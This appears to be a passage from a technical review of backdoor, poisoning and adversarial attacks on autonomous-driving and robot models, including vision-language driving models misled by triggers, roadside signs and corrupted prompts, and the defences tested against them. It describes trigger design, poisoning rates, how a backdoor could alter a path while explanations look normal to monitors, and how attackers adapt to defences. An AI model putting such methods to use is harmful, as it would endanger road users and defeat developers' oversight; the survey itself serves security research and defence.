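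*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that leaves recorded actions unchanged. The attacker makes faint changes to videos of safe robot demonstrations. When a world model that has not been tampered with uses these videos to generate more training data, the changes cause prediction errors that favour the attacker's chosen action. This planted a backdoor in a robot's policy, but the attacker needs the world model's weights to calculate the changes.

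The 5% poisoning rate in *BadDreamer* may be hard to reach in practice. *BadDreamer* fine-tuned VaViM on nuScenes alone, but nuScenes made up only 1.28% of the 5.2 million clips that Bartoccioni and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Poisoning 5% of the nuScenes clips in that mixture would affect 0.064% of all the clips, about one-eightieth of the rate tested.

### When the trigger is also the hazard

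Unlike most backdoor triggers, the rider here is also the likely victim. Anyone in similar yellow clothing could set off the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to be present but also can't choose the time or place. In a city where a delivery company uses yellow uniforms, the backdoor could be triggered many times a day. A crash might look like an ordinary failure to detect a cyclist until investigators compared several crashes and found that the riders were dressed alike.

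## Vision-language driving models attacked in both ways

*BadDreamer* used an everyday sight, a delivery rider, as a trigger. Earlier studies had used balloons and traffic cones as triggers in vision-language driving models. After training, such models have also been misled by printed signs, roadside posters and misspelt instructions. Researchers can therefore compare backdoors and adversarial attacks on these models, although most of the experiments scored a sentence or a single recommended action rather than a drive.

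### From a question to a driving decision

A vision-language model converts camera images into the same numerical format as words, so that a language model can process both together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write this as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)),

where I is the image and p is the text prompt. The functions f_v and f_t convert them to the shared format, and the language model f_l generates the output y.

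Driving systems use the output of vision-language models in different ways. DriveLM asks the model a series of questions about a driving scene, starting with what is ahead and ending with what the car should do. In hybrid systems, the model picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a conventional planner works out the steering and speed. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a path and a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

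Because the same language model processes both images and text, words on a sign can act as an instruction to the car. Errors in the written prompt can also change the car's path, even if the camera images are perfect.

### Backdoors in the answers

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes an attack called BadVLMDriver. The attacker supplies the finished driving model and so controls its training. They use an image editor to add an object, such as a red balloon or a football, to 3,000 nuScenes images, and a language model to rewrite the answers to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They then train the driving model on these images and the 3,000 originals, which keep their normal answers.

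The originals are essential for hiding the backdoor. Without them, the model recommended the dangerous action in 96–100% of ordinary scenes. Varied wording also helps hide it, since the model gave false alarms in 35–83% of ordinary scenes when all the poisoned answers used one fixed sentence.

With both precautions, the attack succeeded on 57–90% of edited test images, depending on the object, action and model, and false alarms stayed below 4%. The same editor produced the training and test images, so the model could have learned to recognise traces of the editing. To address this, the team also collected real photographs at varying distances. For 100 photographs of people holding balloons, the model recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. This is good evidence that a physical object can activate the backdoor, and some evidence that it can do so at different distances. But each photograph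 was a separate test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would keep giving the same answer as a car approached.

An attacker who can poison only part of someone else's data has a harder task. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds faint reflections of objects such as bicycles and buses to the front-camera images. It keeps the correct answers but puts a long, irrelevant passage, such as a funny story, before each one to delay the model's decision.

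With 10% of the images poisoned, the reflection produced the extra text in 0% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 20% increased the success rate of a bicycle reflection from 3% to 71% on LLaMA-Adapter, the larger of the two models tested.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GLA, an attack that combines a visual trigger, graffiti on a wall, with a textual one, a question translated into another language such as Chinese. The target is a small question-answering model that they call DriveVLM, not the larger driving system of the same name.

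According to the results tables, the attack on the larger version of the model succeeded 75% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, 95% at 5% and 100% at 10%, for an average of 90%. The attack on the smaller version averaged 86.7%. The abstract wrongly gives 90% as the success rate at a poisoning rate of 10%, and the introduction wrongly implies that it also holds at 2.5%.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of the training data | Success rate | False alarms |
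|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon, cone, football, rose or fire hydrant | Half of the attacker's own training set | 57–90% | 0–3.7% |
| Reflection | 10% | 0–46% | Not reported |
| Reflection of a bicycle or car | 20% | 61–71% | Not reported |
| Graffiti and second language (larger model) | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 75%, 95%, 100% | 0% |
| Graffiti alone (larger model) | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 5%, 10%, 20% | 6.2%, 0%, 0% |
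| Second language alone (larger model) | 2.5%, 5%, 10% | 95%, 90%, 100% | 0% |

Most of GLA's success comes from the second language. On the larger model, the second language alone averaged a 95% success rate, compared with 12% for graffiti alone. On the smaller model, the averages were 85% and 30%. The individual success rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 test questions. That would be too few to show that adding graffiti made the attack less effective, but enough to show that graffiti alone was much weaker.

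This makes GLA much less practical as a roadside attack. Someone outside the car can paint a wall but can't change the language of the driving software's prompts. A passenger who talks to the car could change the language, but an innocent passenger might also set off the backdoor that way. The false-alarm rate is for clean inputs, so it doesn't show how the poisoned model responds to an ordinary question in Chinese with no graffiti in view.

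Wang and colleagues also report that the backdoor improved the model's normal answers. Some scores for word overlap with the reference answers rose, but two of the seven quality measures fell at every poisoning rate. The rival triggers they tested also raised some overlap scores, so the gains probably have little to do with graffiti or translation.

The three studies suggest that a purely visual trigger needs a lot of poisoned data to work in these models. BadVLMDriver's high success rates assume an attacker who builds the whole training set. The models and target answers differ too much across the studies to separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the trigger, but the reflection tests, which varied the rate within one model, also suggest that the rate matters.

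### How long is a delay?

Liu and colleagues inferred the delay caused by their reflections from the length of the models' answers, rather than measuring it in seconds. In one example, a reflected motorbike raised LLaMA-Adapter's average answer from 177 to 229 words. If a model produced 50 words per second, a speed chosen here for illustration, the extra words would take about one second, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 14 metres.

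But at the same speed, the normal answer would already take 3.5 seconds, so a car that waited for the whole answer would be too slow for emergency braking even without an attack. The delay would matter more in a system that normally gives short answers.

Ordinary reflections might also trigger the backdoor. It partly worked with objects and camera views not used in training, and motorbikes were especially effective at triggering a bicycle backdoor. Windscreens and shop windows constantly reflect traffic, so the lack of a false-alarm rate is a serious omission.

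The results for normal performance are also incomplete. The main results table has no unpoisoned model for comparison. The answer-quality score of Qwen2-VL, the smaller model, ranged from 25 to 72 out of 100 across its poisoned versions, so some of them may have been too poor to use.

### Signs and posters

CHAI, an attack by Burbano and colleagues, puts a readable sign in front of the camera and needs no access to the model's training. In the driving test, a car is waiting at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it, and the sign carries an instruction to go. The attacker can query the model beforehand and knows its prompt but not its weights.

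A simple command doesn't always work. A sign reading "Proceed", for example, failed in one set of colours but succeeded in another. CHAI therefore uses a language model to suggest phrases, then searches for a combination of wording and colours that works across several images.

The team tested two general-purpose models on DriveLM's questions. With the sign in view, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action about 82% of the time, both on the images used to design the sign and on new ones. Without the sign, it did so 2–6% of the time. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action 51–55% of the time with the sign and 29–33% without it. The sign added only about 18 to 25 percentage points. On a small robot car with printed signs, the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time.

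A developer can't make the model ignore all writing, because drivers have to obey some of it. A temporary sign at roadworks may contradict the map and the lane markings, and handling such exceptions is one reason to put a language model in a car.

DriveLM's questions also provide the closest comparison with the backdoors. The sign changed GPT-4o's decision more often than any reflection trigger worked at a poisoning rate of 10%, and much more often than graffiti alone worked on GLA's larger model. The models and target answers differ, so this is not a fair ranking, but an attacker who wants one wrong decision may not need a backdoor. The advantage of poisoning is that passers-by would not recognise a trigger such as a balloon as an instruction to the car.

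Posters without readable commands can mislead models too. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. They placed an optimised pattern on a bus shelter near a crossing to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and a larger one on a highway billboard to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The attacker has no access to the model's weights but sends it about 6,000 queries for each pattern.

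| Model | Dangerous advice at the crossing | Dangerous advice on the highway | Dangerous advice without the pattern | Pedestrian mentioned, without and with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3%, 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7%, 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6%, 48.2% |

Across both scenes, the combined rates were 73.5% for OmniDrive, 75.0% for LeapVAD and 76.0% for Dolphins. These differences are within the published margins of error, so the results don't establish that any of the three designs is safer overall. The results also don't include a random pattern in the same place, the control that made DERAIL's patch results on DiffusionDrive easier to interpret.

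The percentages are the share of individual frames, taken every half second, in which the model recommended the dangerous action. Fernandez and colleagues call the tests closed-loop but report no crashes or driven paths. Each sequence runs until the car has passed the pattern, even at the crossing, where a model that worked properly would have stopped the car. The car therefore probably followed a fixed course while the models generated recommendations from the camera images.

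The wrong advice tended to persist. The longest unbroken run of dangerous recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the model and scene, compared with about five if a 75% success rate were spread at random over ten frames. But the highway figures are hard to reconcile, because a car at 85 km/h covers almost 12 metres between frames. A run of seven frames therefore spans about 70 metres, yet the paper states that the patterns failed beyond 30 metres.

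*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a much less conspicuous patch, which covers about 1% of the image and changes each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255. The patch is meant to make a model report a stop sign that isn't there. When asked which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision, GPT-4o gave an answer that matched the phantom sign for 40.3% of 992 nuScenes images, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 14.5%.

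These rates come from general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. Guo and colleagues excluded driving models such as Dolphins, which they considered too closely fitted to particular data. The attacker needs no access to the target model but computes a new patch for each image, which takes about two and a half minutes. A printed patch would also have to closely match the surface behind it, because the patch differs so little from the original image. The team tested physical patches in ten real scenes, but the main results are for edited images.

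### Do the stated reasons control the path?

A person or program could check a driving model's explanation before the car acts, but this offers protection only if the explanation determines the path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between explanation and path on Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They corrupted the written instruction with typing errors, scrambled words and random capital letters, and left the images unchanged. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must be able to alter the text before it reaches the model.

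The abstract gives success rates of up to 89% on reasoning and up to 72% on paths in closed-loop simulation. Only the 72% comes from the closed-loop test, in which the model received a single random corruption at each step. The 89% comes from an open-loop test, in which the attacker could try up to 100 corrupted versions of an instruction and needed only one to succeed.

| Model | Reasoning, open-loop | Path, open-loop | Reasoning, closed-loop | Path, closed-loop |
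|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 76.5–88.9% | 33.6% | 48–62% | 72% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42.2–62.6% | 11.5% | 40–44% | 48% |

The ranges cover different parts of the explanation, such as the object it mentions or the action it proposes. An open-loop attack on the path succeeds if it adds more than one metre of error. In the closed-loop test, the added error, averaged over several consecutive steps, must exceed a threshold.

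One corruption per step may have moved the path more often than the best of 100 because small errors can accumulate during a drive, and each drive offers many chances to cross the threshold. Chance probably also contributes. Teymoorianfard and colleagues compare each attacked drive with a clean one and subtract the clean drive's error, but two clean drives can also diverge in a simulator with random elements. Comparing pairs of clean drives would show how many "successes" occur without an attack.

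Most of the successful attacks did not cause a crash. The 72% is 36 of the 50 test drives, while the attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only about three or four collisions.

The explanation and the path were only weakly connected. In the open-loop tests on Alpamayo 1, the collision rate was 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points lower when attacks succeeded in changing the meaning of the explanation. Successful attacks on the path raised the rate by 5.8 points, to 15.6%. Large changes in the path sometimes came with little change in the explanation. This fits the earlier finding that SimLingo's written reasoning made no clear difference on most test routes.

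The patch tests on LeapVAD suggest a similar gap. The model mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6%. The evidence is imperfect because the team counted mentions by searching for keywords, so a sentence saying there was no pedestrian would also count.

Correctly spelled malicious instructions had little effect on Alpamayo 1. Its average path error was 0.84–0.88 metres with these instructions and 0.93 metres with a neutral one. But GPT-4o often followed CHAI's signs. A model trained to produce paths may therefore be harder to control with words, but the comparison is indirect because the malicious words were in Alpamayo's prompt, not in the scene, and signs might affect it differently.

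Navigation commands are a more plausible route for an attacker to corrupt a real car's instructions than the speech recognition errors Teymoorianfard and colleagues point to. A standard prompt stored in the software doesn't pass through a microphone, and speech recognition more often produces a wrong word than a scrambled one. Corrupting the navigation commands sent to Alpamayo 1.5 changed the path in 12.4% of open-loop cases, about as often as corrupting the main instruction.

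### From sentences to driving

Object triggers look much more effective in these models than the few results for camera-based planners would suggest, probably mainly because of how the studies measure success. BadVLMDriver counts an attack as successful if the model responds to one image with one dangerous sentence. It doesn't test whether a controller would carry out the instruction or whether the model would change it when a new image arrives half a second later. "Accelerate suddenly" also counts as a full success whether the car would gain 2 km/h or 20.

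An attacker can also change a choice between words more easily than a path, because a small perturbation can reverse the choice completely. The same is true of Kalra and colleagues' racing policy, which chooses among five actions.

The models may also learn such triggers more easily because of their earlier training. They have already learned from vast numbers of captioned pictures what a balloon looks like at different sizes, so the attacker only has to teach them a new response to it. None of these experiments isolates this effect, and the poor results for graffiti alone show that a recognisable pattern is not always enough.

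A success rate for single images does not reliably predict what would happen on the road. Suppose the trigger works on a share p of images and the model answers k times during an approach. If the answers were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be pᵏ, and the chance of at least one wrong answer would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.6 and k = 5, an attack that needs sustained acceleration would then work about 8% of the time, while one that needs a single hard brake would work about 99% of the time. Answers to successive images are not independent, so the real figures would be closer together, and measuring them would require a driving test.

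Driving tests already provide evidence on adversarial attacks. The changing screen in *Beyond Crash* led SimLingo, which outputs a path, to the attacker's destination on most routes. The corrupted instructions also moved Alpamayo off its normal course, though mostly without a collision.

None of the three backdoor studies tested the path a car actually drives. The closest evidence comes from robot arms, where INFUSE's mug trigger usually worked even though the arm kept receiving new images. An object can therefore control a long series of movements if the attacker controls the training. An attacker could probably plant a similar backdoor in a vision-language planner by falsifying the recorded paths in its training data. BadVLMDriver's 92% does not estimate how often the car would crash.

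The weak connection between explanation and path could hinder such an attacker, because a backdoor that changed only the explanation might not affect the driving. It could also help, since a backdoor that changed only the path could send the car towards a pedestrian while the explanation still described a normal stop, and anyone monitoring the explanations would miss the attack.

### Cars that don't rely on one model

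Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, objects that sign attacks matter only for cars that rely solely on a vision-language model. In a car with separate safety systems, a sign might cause the model to drive through a crossing, but another system could still detect the pedestrians and brake.

Mobileye's objection is partly right. Burbano and colleagues scored the model's commands, so their results don't show that a car with independent safety systems would obey the sign. Experiments on other driving software also support the objection. TCP's route check overrode the steering patches, and emergency braking with its own sensor protected OpenPilot from false distances.

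But a safety system can overrule only the errors it can detect. TCP's route check did nothing when a patch made the car stop, and a phantom stop sign could exploit the same weakness. A sign that sent the car down a closed but empty road might not trigger a collision detector.

If the carmaker added the language model to handle unusual scenes that the other software can't, the car relies on it most when the rest of the system is least able to check its decision. Having several systems therefore doesn't meet Mobileye's condition unless at least one of them can recognise the particular error and has the authority to correct it.

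The same reasoning applies to backdoors. If a child's balloon triggers the model to recommend acceleration, emergency braking might protect the child. It would not help if the balloon made the model brake suddenly with a lorry behind, because an emergency braking system can add braking but normally can't cancel it.

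## Defences tested against each kind of attack

Emergency braking and route checks act only after the planner has chosen a bad path. Developers can also train the planner to withstand attacks, search it for a backdoor before using it, or repair the camera images while the planner runs.

### Adversarial training of UniAD and VAD

The usual defence against faint image changes is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs. The developer looks for model weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

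max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct answer. For each example, an inner search finds the most harmful change δ within the budget ε. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm.

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts adversarial training to UniAD and VAD, which have several internal stages. Its method, MA²T, adds noise at five points in UniAD, which are the camera images, the links from tracking and from mapping to motion forecasting, and the links from motion forecasting to occupancy forecasting and to planning. MA²T chooses the noise at every point to increase the combined loss of all the stages. This gave stronger protection than choosing noise to increase each stage's own loss.

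MA²T also adjusts each stage's weight in the combined loss. Every 100 batches, it divides each stage's latest loss by the previous one. A high ratio means the stage is improving slowly, so MA²T raises its weight. In UniAD the weights hardly moved, reaching 1.023 for planning and 0.981 for mapping, although the published formula should spread them much further apart. Without the reweighting, planning error under attack rose from 1.23 to 1.31 metres. But the main results give 1.72 metres for an attack with the same settings, so even this small benefit is uncertain.

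The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds. "Standard" is the average result for four ordinary kinds of adversarial training. In the black-box tests, the attacker computes the noise using another model and adds it to the images.

| Attack | UniAD: no defence | UniAD: standard | UniAD: MA²T | VAD: no defence | VAD: standard | VAD: MA²T |
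|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| White-box, one step | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| White-box, five steps | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| White-box, AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| Black-box, noise from the same type of planner | 1.93 | 2.11 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Black-box, noise from the other planner | 2.12 | 2.11 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
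| Black-box, noise from an adversarially trained planner | 2.23 | 2.03 | 1.69 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 1.23 |

AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, added 1.47 metres of error to the undefended UniAD planner but only 0.50 metres to UniAD trained with MA²T. MA²T increased error on clean images by 0.20 metres and took three days of training on eight graphics processors. Standard adversarial training did better than MA²T against the weakest attack but hardly helped against AutoAttack.

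The case for using MA²T on VAD is much weaker. It never reduced VAD's error under attack by more than 0.11 metres, and it increased the error on clean images by 0.35 metres. The protected VAD also had a lower error under the five-step attack (0.89 metres) than with no attack (1.08 metres), which makes little sense because the attack is meant to increase the error. The undefended UniAD also has a clean error of 1.08 metres, so the figure may have been copied by mistake. If so, the actual increase in VAD's clean error could be smaller.

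The white-box budget of 0.2 has no stated scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 it would be 51 steps out of 255, about six times DERAIL's usual budget, so the two studies' results aren't comparable.

A smaller distance error doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes, so the closed-loop test matters more. Zhang and colleagues added one noise pattern to every camera image in CARLA. UniAD's driving score fell only from 39.4 to 37.9, which left the defence little to restore. VAD's fell from 37.7 to 25.6. With MA²T, VAD's score under the same attack is given as 35.4 in the results table but 26.9 in the text, so the defence recovered either most of the loss or very little of it. The team reported no closed-loop score for the protected planners without an attack, so the defence's effect on normal driving is unknown.

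### Training on dangerous traffic

MA²T appears to have no direct successor for newer planners that score candidate paths. The closest recent work trains such planners against adversarial traffic instead of altered pixels. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., 2026) first examines why DiffusionDrive crashes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that inserts hazards into real scenes. In 95.9% of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but still drove into it.

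To find the planner's weak points, the team had to calculate how a small change in another car's movement would change the planned path. Doing this through rendered video would take far too long, so they copied the planning stage and used a small adapter to give the copy the true positions of cars and lanes. They then searched for movements that would cause a collision and rejected the 15% that left no safe escape path. For the rest, they computed an escape path and used it as the correct answer in training.

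Fine-tuning on 50 rendered scenes, mixed with ordinary driving, cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 6.7 percentage points when it trained on scenes designed against SparseDrive, compared with 18.3 points when it trained on scenes designed against itself. Training each planner on scenes designed against it would therefore probably help more than using a shared library of dangerous scenes.

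This is good evidence that targeted training improves a planner's reactions to other vehicles. It doesn't show whether such training helps against DERAIL, which changes the image without changing the traffic.

### Why a robust planner can still have a backdoor

Adversarial training aims to keep a model's answer the same within a small region around each training image. A trigger usually lies outside that region. The red square in the racing game covered only nine pixels, but it changed them by far more than a typical perturbation budget allows. A balloon or a traffic cone changes many more pixels. The trigger in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* is a manoeuvre by two other cars, which a limit on pixel changes doesn't describe.

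Adversarial training on poisoned data could make a backdoor stronger. In that data, the label y for an image with the trigger is the attacker's chosen behaviour, so a low loss means that the planner produces this behaviour reliably, even when noise partly hides the trigger.

This argument is inferred from the training objective, because the MA²T experiments included no poisoned planner. Other defences applied before or during training, such as smoothing, DP-SGD and data screening, have been unreliable against backdoors.

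### Further training on clean data

A developer who receives a suspicious model could train it further on clean data. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, tested this defence on small path planners for robots. These planners receive an overhead map, a start and a goal, with no camera view of traffic. A neural network helps a conventional search program decide which points on the map to explore.

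The trigger is a small mark on the map that makes the planner, for example, trap the robot in one area or send it back and forth to waste energy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 94–98% of unseen maps, depending on the planner and dataset.

The trigger for one of the four backdoors still worked 85–92% of the time after further training on clean maps. Paths on ordinary maps became slightly shorter, so a developer who checked only normal performance would have seen an improvement.

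Xiong and Jagannathan do not establish the cause. One likely reason is that clean maps never activate the hidden rule, so training has no error to correct. The rule then fades only if the weights that store it change for some other reason. INFUSE survived in robot arms, which fits this explanation, since its attacker chose the parts of the network that change least.

### Reconstructing the trigger

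Xiong and Jagannathan also tried to find the trigger by working backwards from the behaviour it causes. The defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that

maximise φ(f(m ⊙ M + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ)).

M is a clean map, and the mask determines where the pattern replaces it. The function φ is positive when the planned path shows the suspected behaviour, such as staying in one area. The search covers many maps, because a planted trigger should work on nearly all of them.

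In poisoned planners, a clear pattern emerged only when the defender specified the right behaviour, and it resembled the real trigger. Unpoisoned planners produced no clear pattern for any of the four behaviours. The results don't include a detection or false-alarm rate. The published score measures how closely the recovered pattern matches the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have.

Needing to know the attacker's aim may be less of an obstacle in driving, because a developer could test for a short list of dangerous behaviours such as sudden braking or swerving. A bigger obstacle is that harmful patterns also exist for unpoisoned planners. DERAIL found a single faint pattern that made an unpoisoned DiffusionDrive collide in about a third of scenes. A search for triggers could turn up similar patterns in any planner, and the developer would have to work out which ones an attacker had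 planted. A search over pixels would also miss a manoeuvre trigger.

### Removing the trigger from the image

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, describe a defence that requires no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim. They tested it against two backdoor attacks, INFUSE and BadVLA, on vision-language-action models that control robot arms, not cars.

Both backdoors left a compact footprint inside the model. TrustVLA calculates an uncertainty value for each small region of the image at each layer of the network:

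U = V / (E + 2V),

where V is the number of possible output tokens and E is the total evidence for them. In a normal scene, U varies from region to region. A trigger seems to add a large amount of evidence everywhere, which pushes all the values towards zero and makes them nearly uniform. The network's later layers also give unusual weight to a small area around the trigger.

TrustVLA combines several such signs into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold set on clean runs, the system temporarily masks small areas, each at most 6% of the image, and checks whether the score returns to normal. If masking an area does this, the system fills in that area to match its surroundings, and the arm continues. If no area passes the check, the system switches to a safe mode.

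In simulation, the triggers cut the robot arm's success rate to zero on all four sets of tasks. With TrustVLA, the arm completed 84–98% of tasks when the trigger was in view and 92–99% when it was not. Compressing the images or adding random noise instead left the success rate at zero when the trigger was in view. TrustVLA detected the trigger in 3,989 of the 4,000 runs that contained it and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs.

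TrustVLA also worked on a real robot arm, in 30 runs of each of two tasks. The trigger reduced the poisoned model's successes from 17 to 1 on the first task and from 28 to 1 on the second, and the defence raised them to 15 and 24.

In a separate test of the score, calibrating with five clean samples gave a false-alarm rate of 17%, and calibrating with 40 lowered it to 2.5%. A car encounters far more varied scenes than a robot arm at a table, so it would probably need much more calibration data to keep false alarms low.

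Filling in the image could also be dangerous. In *BadDreamer* the trigger is a rider approaching the car, so removing the trigger would delete the person the car has to avoid. Fu and colleagues say their system should fall back to its safe mode when it can't separate the trigger from an object that matters to the task, but choosing a safe mode for a car in traffic is itself difficult.

### Checking the path before driving it

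A fixed rule that examines only the chosen path could stop a dangerous plan whether it came from altered pixels, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Bouzidi and colleagues propose a geometric or kinematic filter between the scoring stage and the car's controls. No one seems to have measured its effect on DERAIL.

A filter's effectiveness would depend heavily on its rule. A kinematic filter rejects paths that require implausible acceleration or turning. It would probably stop few of DERAIL's collisions, because the planners' candidate paths are based on human driving, and continuing at the same speed into a stopped van requires no unusual manoeuvre. A geometric filter compares the path with the positions of obstacles and road edges, so it could reject that path if it had the van's correct position.

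TCP's GPS-based route rule, which overrode the steering patches, still has the clearest measured effect on an attacked planner. The patches couldn't alter GPS, but many other rules depend on detecting objects. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that this is true of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel and Mobileye proposed for keeping safe distances.

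A correct rule can still fail if its input is false. A car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, so the rule should make it brake for an obstacle 20 metres away. If an attack makes the distance appear 20% longer, the rule uses 24 metres instead and approves the path.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) measured how rule-based emergency braking and cruise control failed in simulation when they inserted errors directly into the lidar's object detections. They did not test an end-to-end planner.

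| Error on the motorway | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 seconds | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Nonexistent obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance appears 20% too long | Less than one second from collision in 18.7% of runs |

Without these errors, there were no collisions in motorway following. When the missing vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Most of the nonexistent obstacles that caused emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so one safeguard is to wait for a detection to persist before acting on it. Ganiuly and colleagues report that this and two other safeguards reduced both collision risk and false braking. But waiting also delays the response to real obstacles, and a car at 108 km/h travels nine metres in 0.3 seconds.

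A backdoor can defeat a path check in the same way. The poisoned model in *BadDreamer* predicts an empty road, so a check that relied on this prediction would let the car drive on. A separate laser scanner could still detect the rider.

Giving the check its own simpler sensing reduces this problem, but the check may then act too late to prevent a collision. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that no conventional monitor can be verifiable, avoid intervening without cause, and still act early enough to prevent every collision it should. Emergency braking is simple enough to verify and rarely intervenes without cause, but it may brake too late. A monitor that uses the car's full perception can act earlier, but it is too complex to verify.

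### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that works against an existing attack may fail against one designed to evade it. The table shows what each defence requires and whether the studies tested it against such an attack.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Aware attacker tested? |
|---|---|---|
| MA²T | The planner's weights and labelled training data | Yes |
| Reconstructing the trigger | The planner's weights, clean maps and the attacker's aim | No |
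| TrustVLA | The model's internal data and some clean runs | Yes, in a small test |
| Geometric path filter | Reliable positions of obstacles and road edges | No |
| AD² image detector | Examples of the attacks it should detect | No |

Zhang and colleagues tested MA²T against a white-box attacker who computes image changes against the protected planner itself, and against three attackers who can add noise inside the planner. Under the worst of the noise attacks, UniAD's error was about 6.0 metres without the defence and about 2.5 metres with it (both calculated from the published reduction of 3.49 metres, or 58%). This is a severe test, but someone with that much access could replace the planned path directly. A test against an attacker who aims to cause collisions, as in DERAIL, would be more informative than one against an attacker who maximises a training error.

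TrustVLA was tested against an attacker who trained the poisoned model to make its internal signs look normal. It detected all 50 triggered runs at each of two strengths of this training, with no false alarms in 50 clean runs. The test used only one set of tasks and two poisoned models, so a better disguise may exist.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that cleaning up the instruction text made corrupted-instruction attacks on Alpamayo much less successful, but they did not address attackers who adapt to the clean-up.

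Attackers could easily adapt to these defences in some cases. An attacker who expects trigger reconstruction can choose a behaviour that the developer is unlikely to list, such as taking one particular motorway exit. The resulting path would also pass a geometric filter, because it contains no obstacles.
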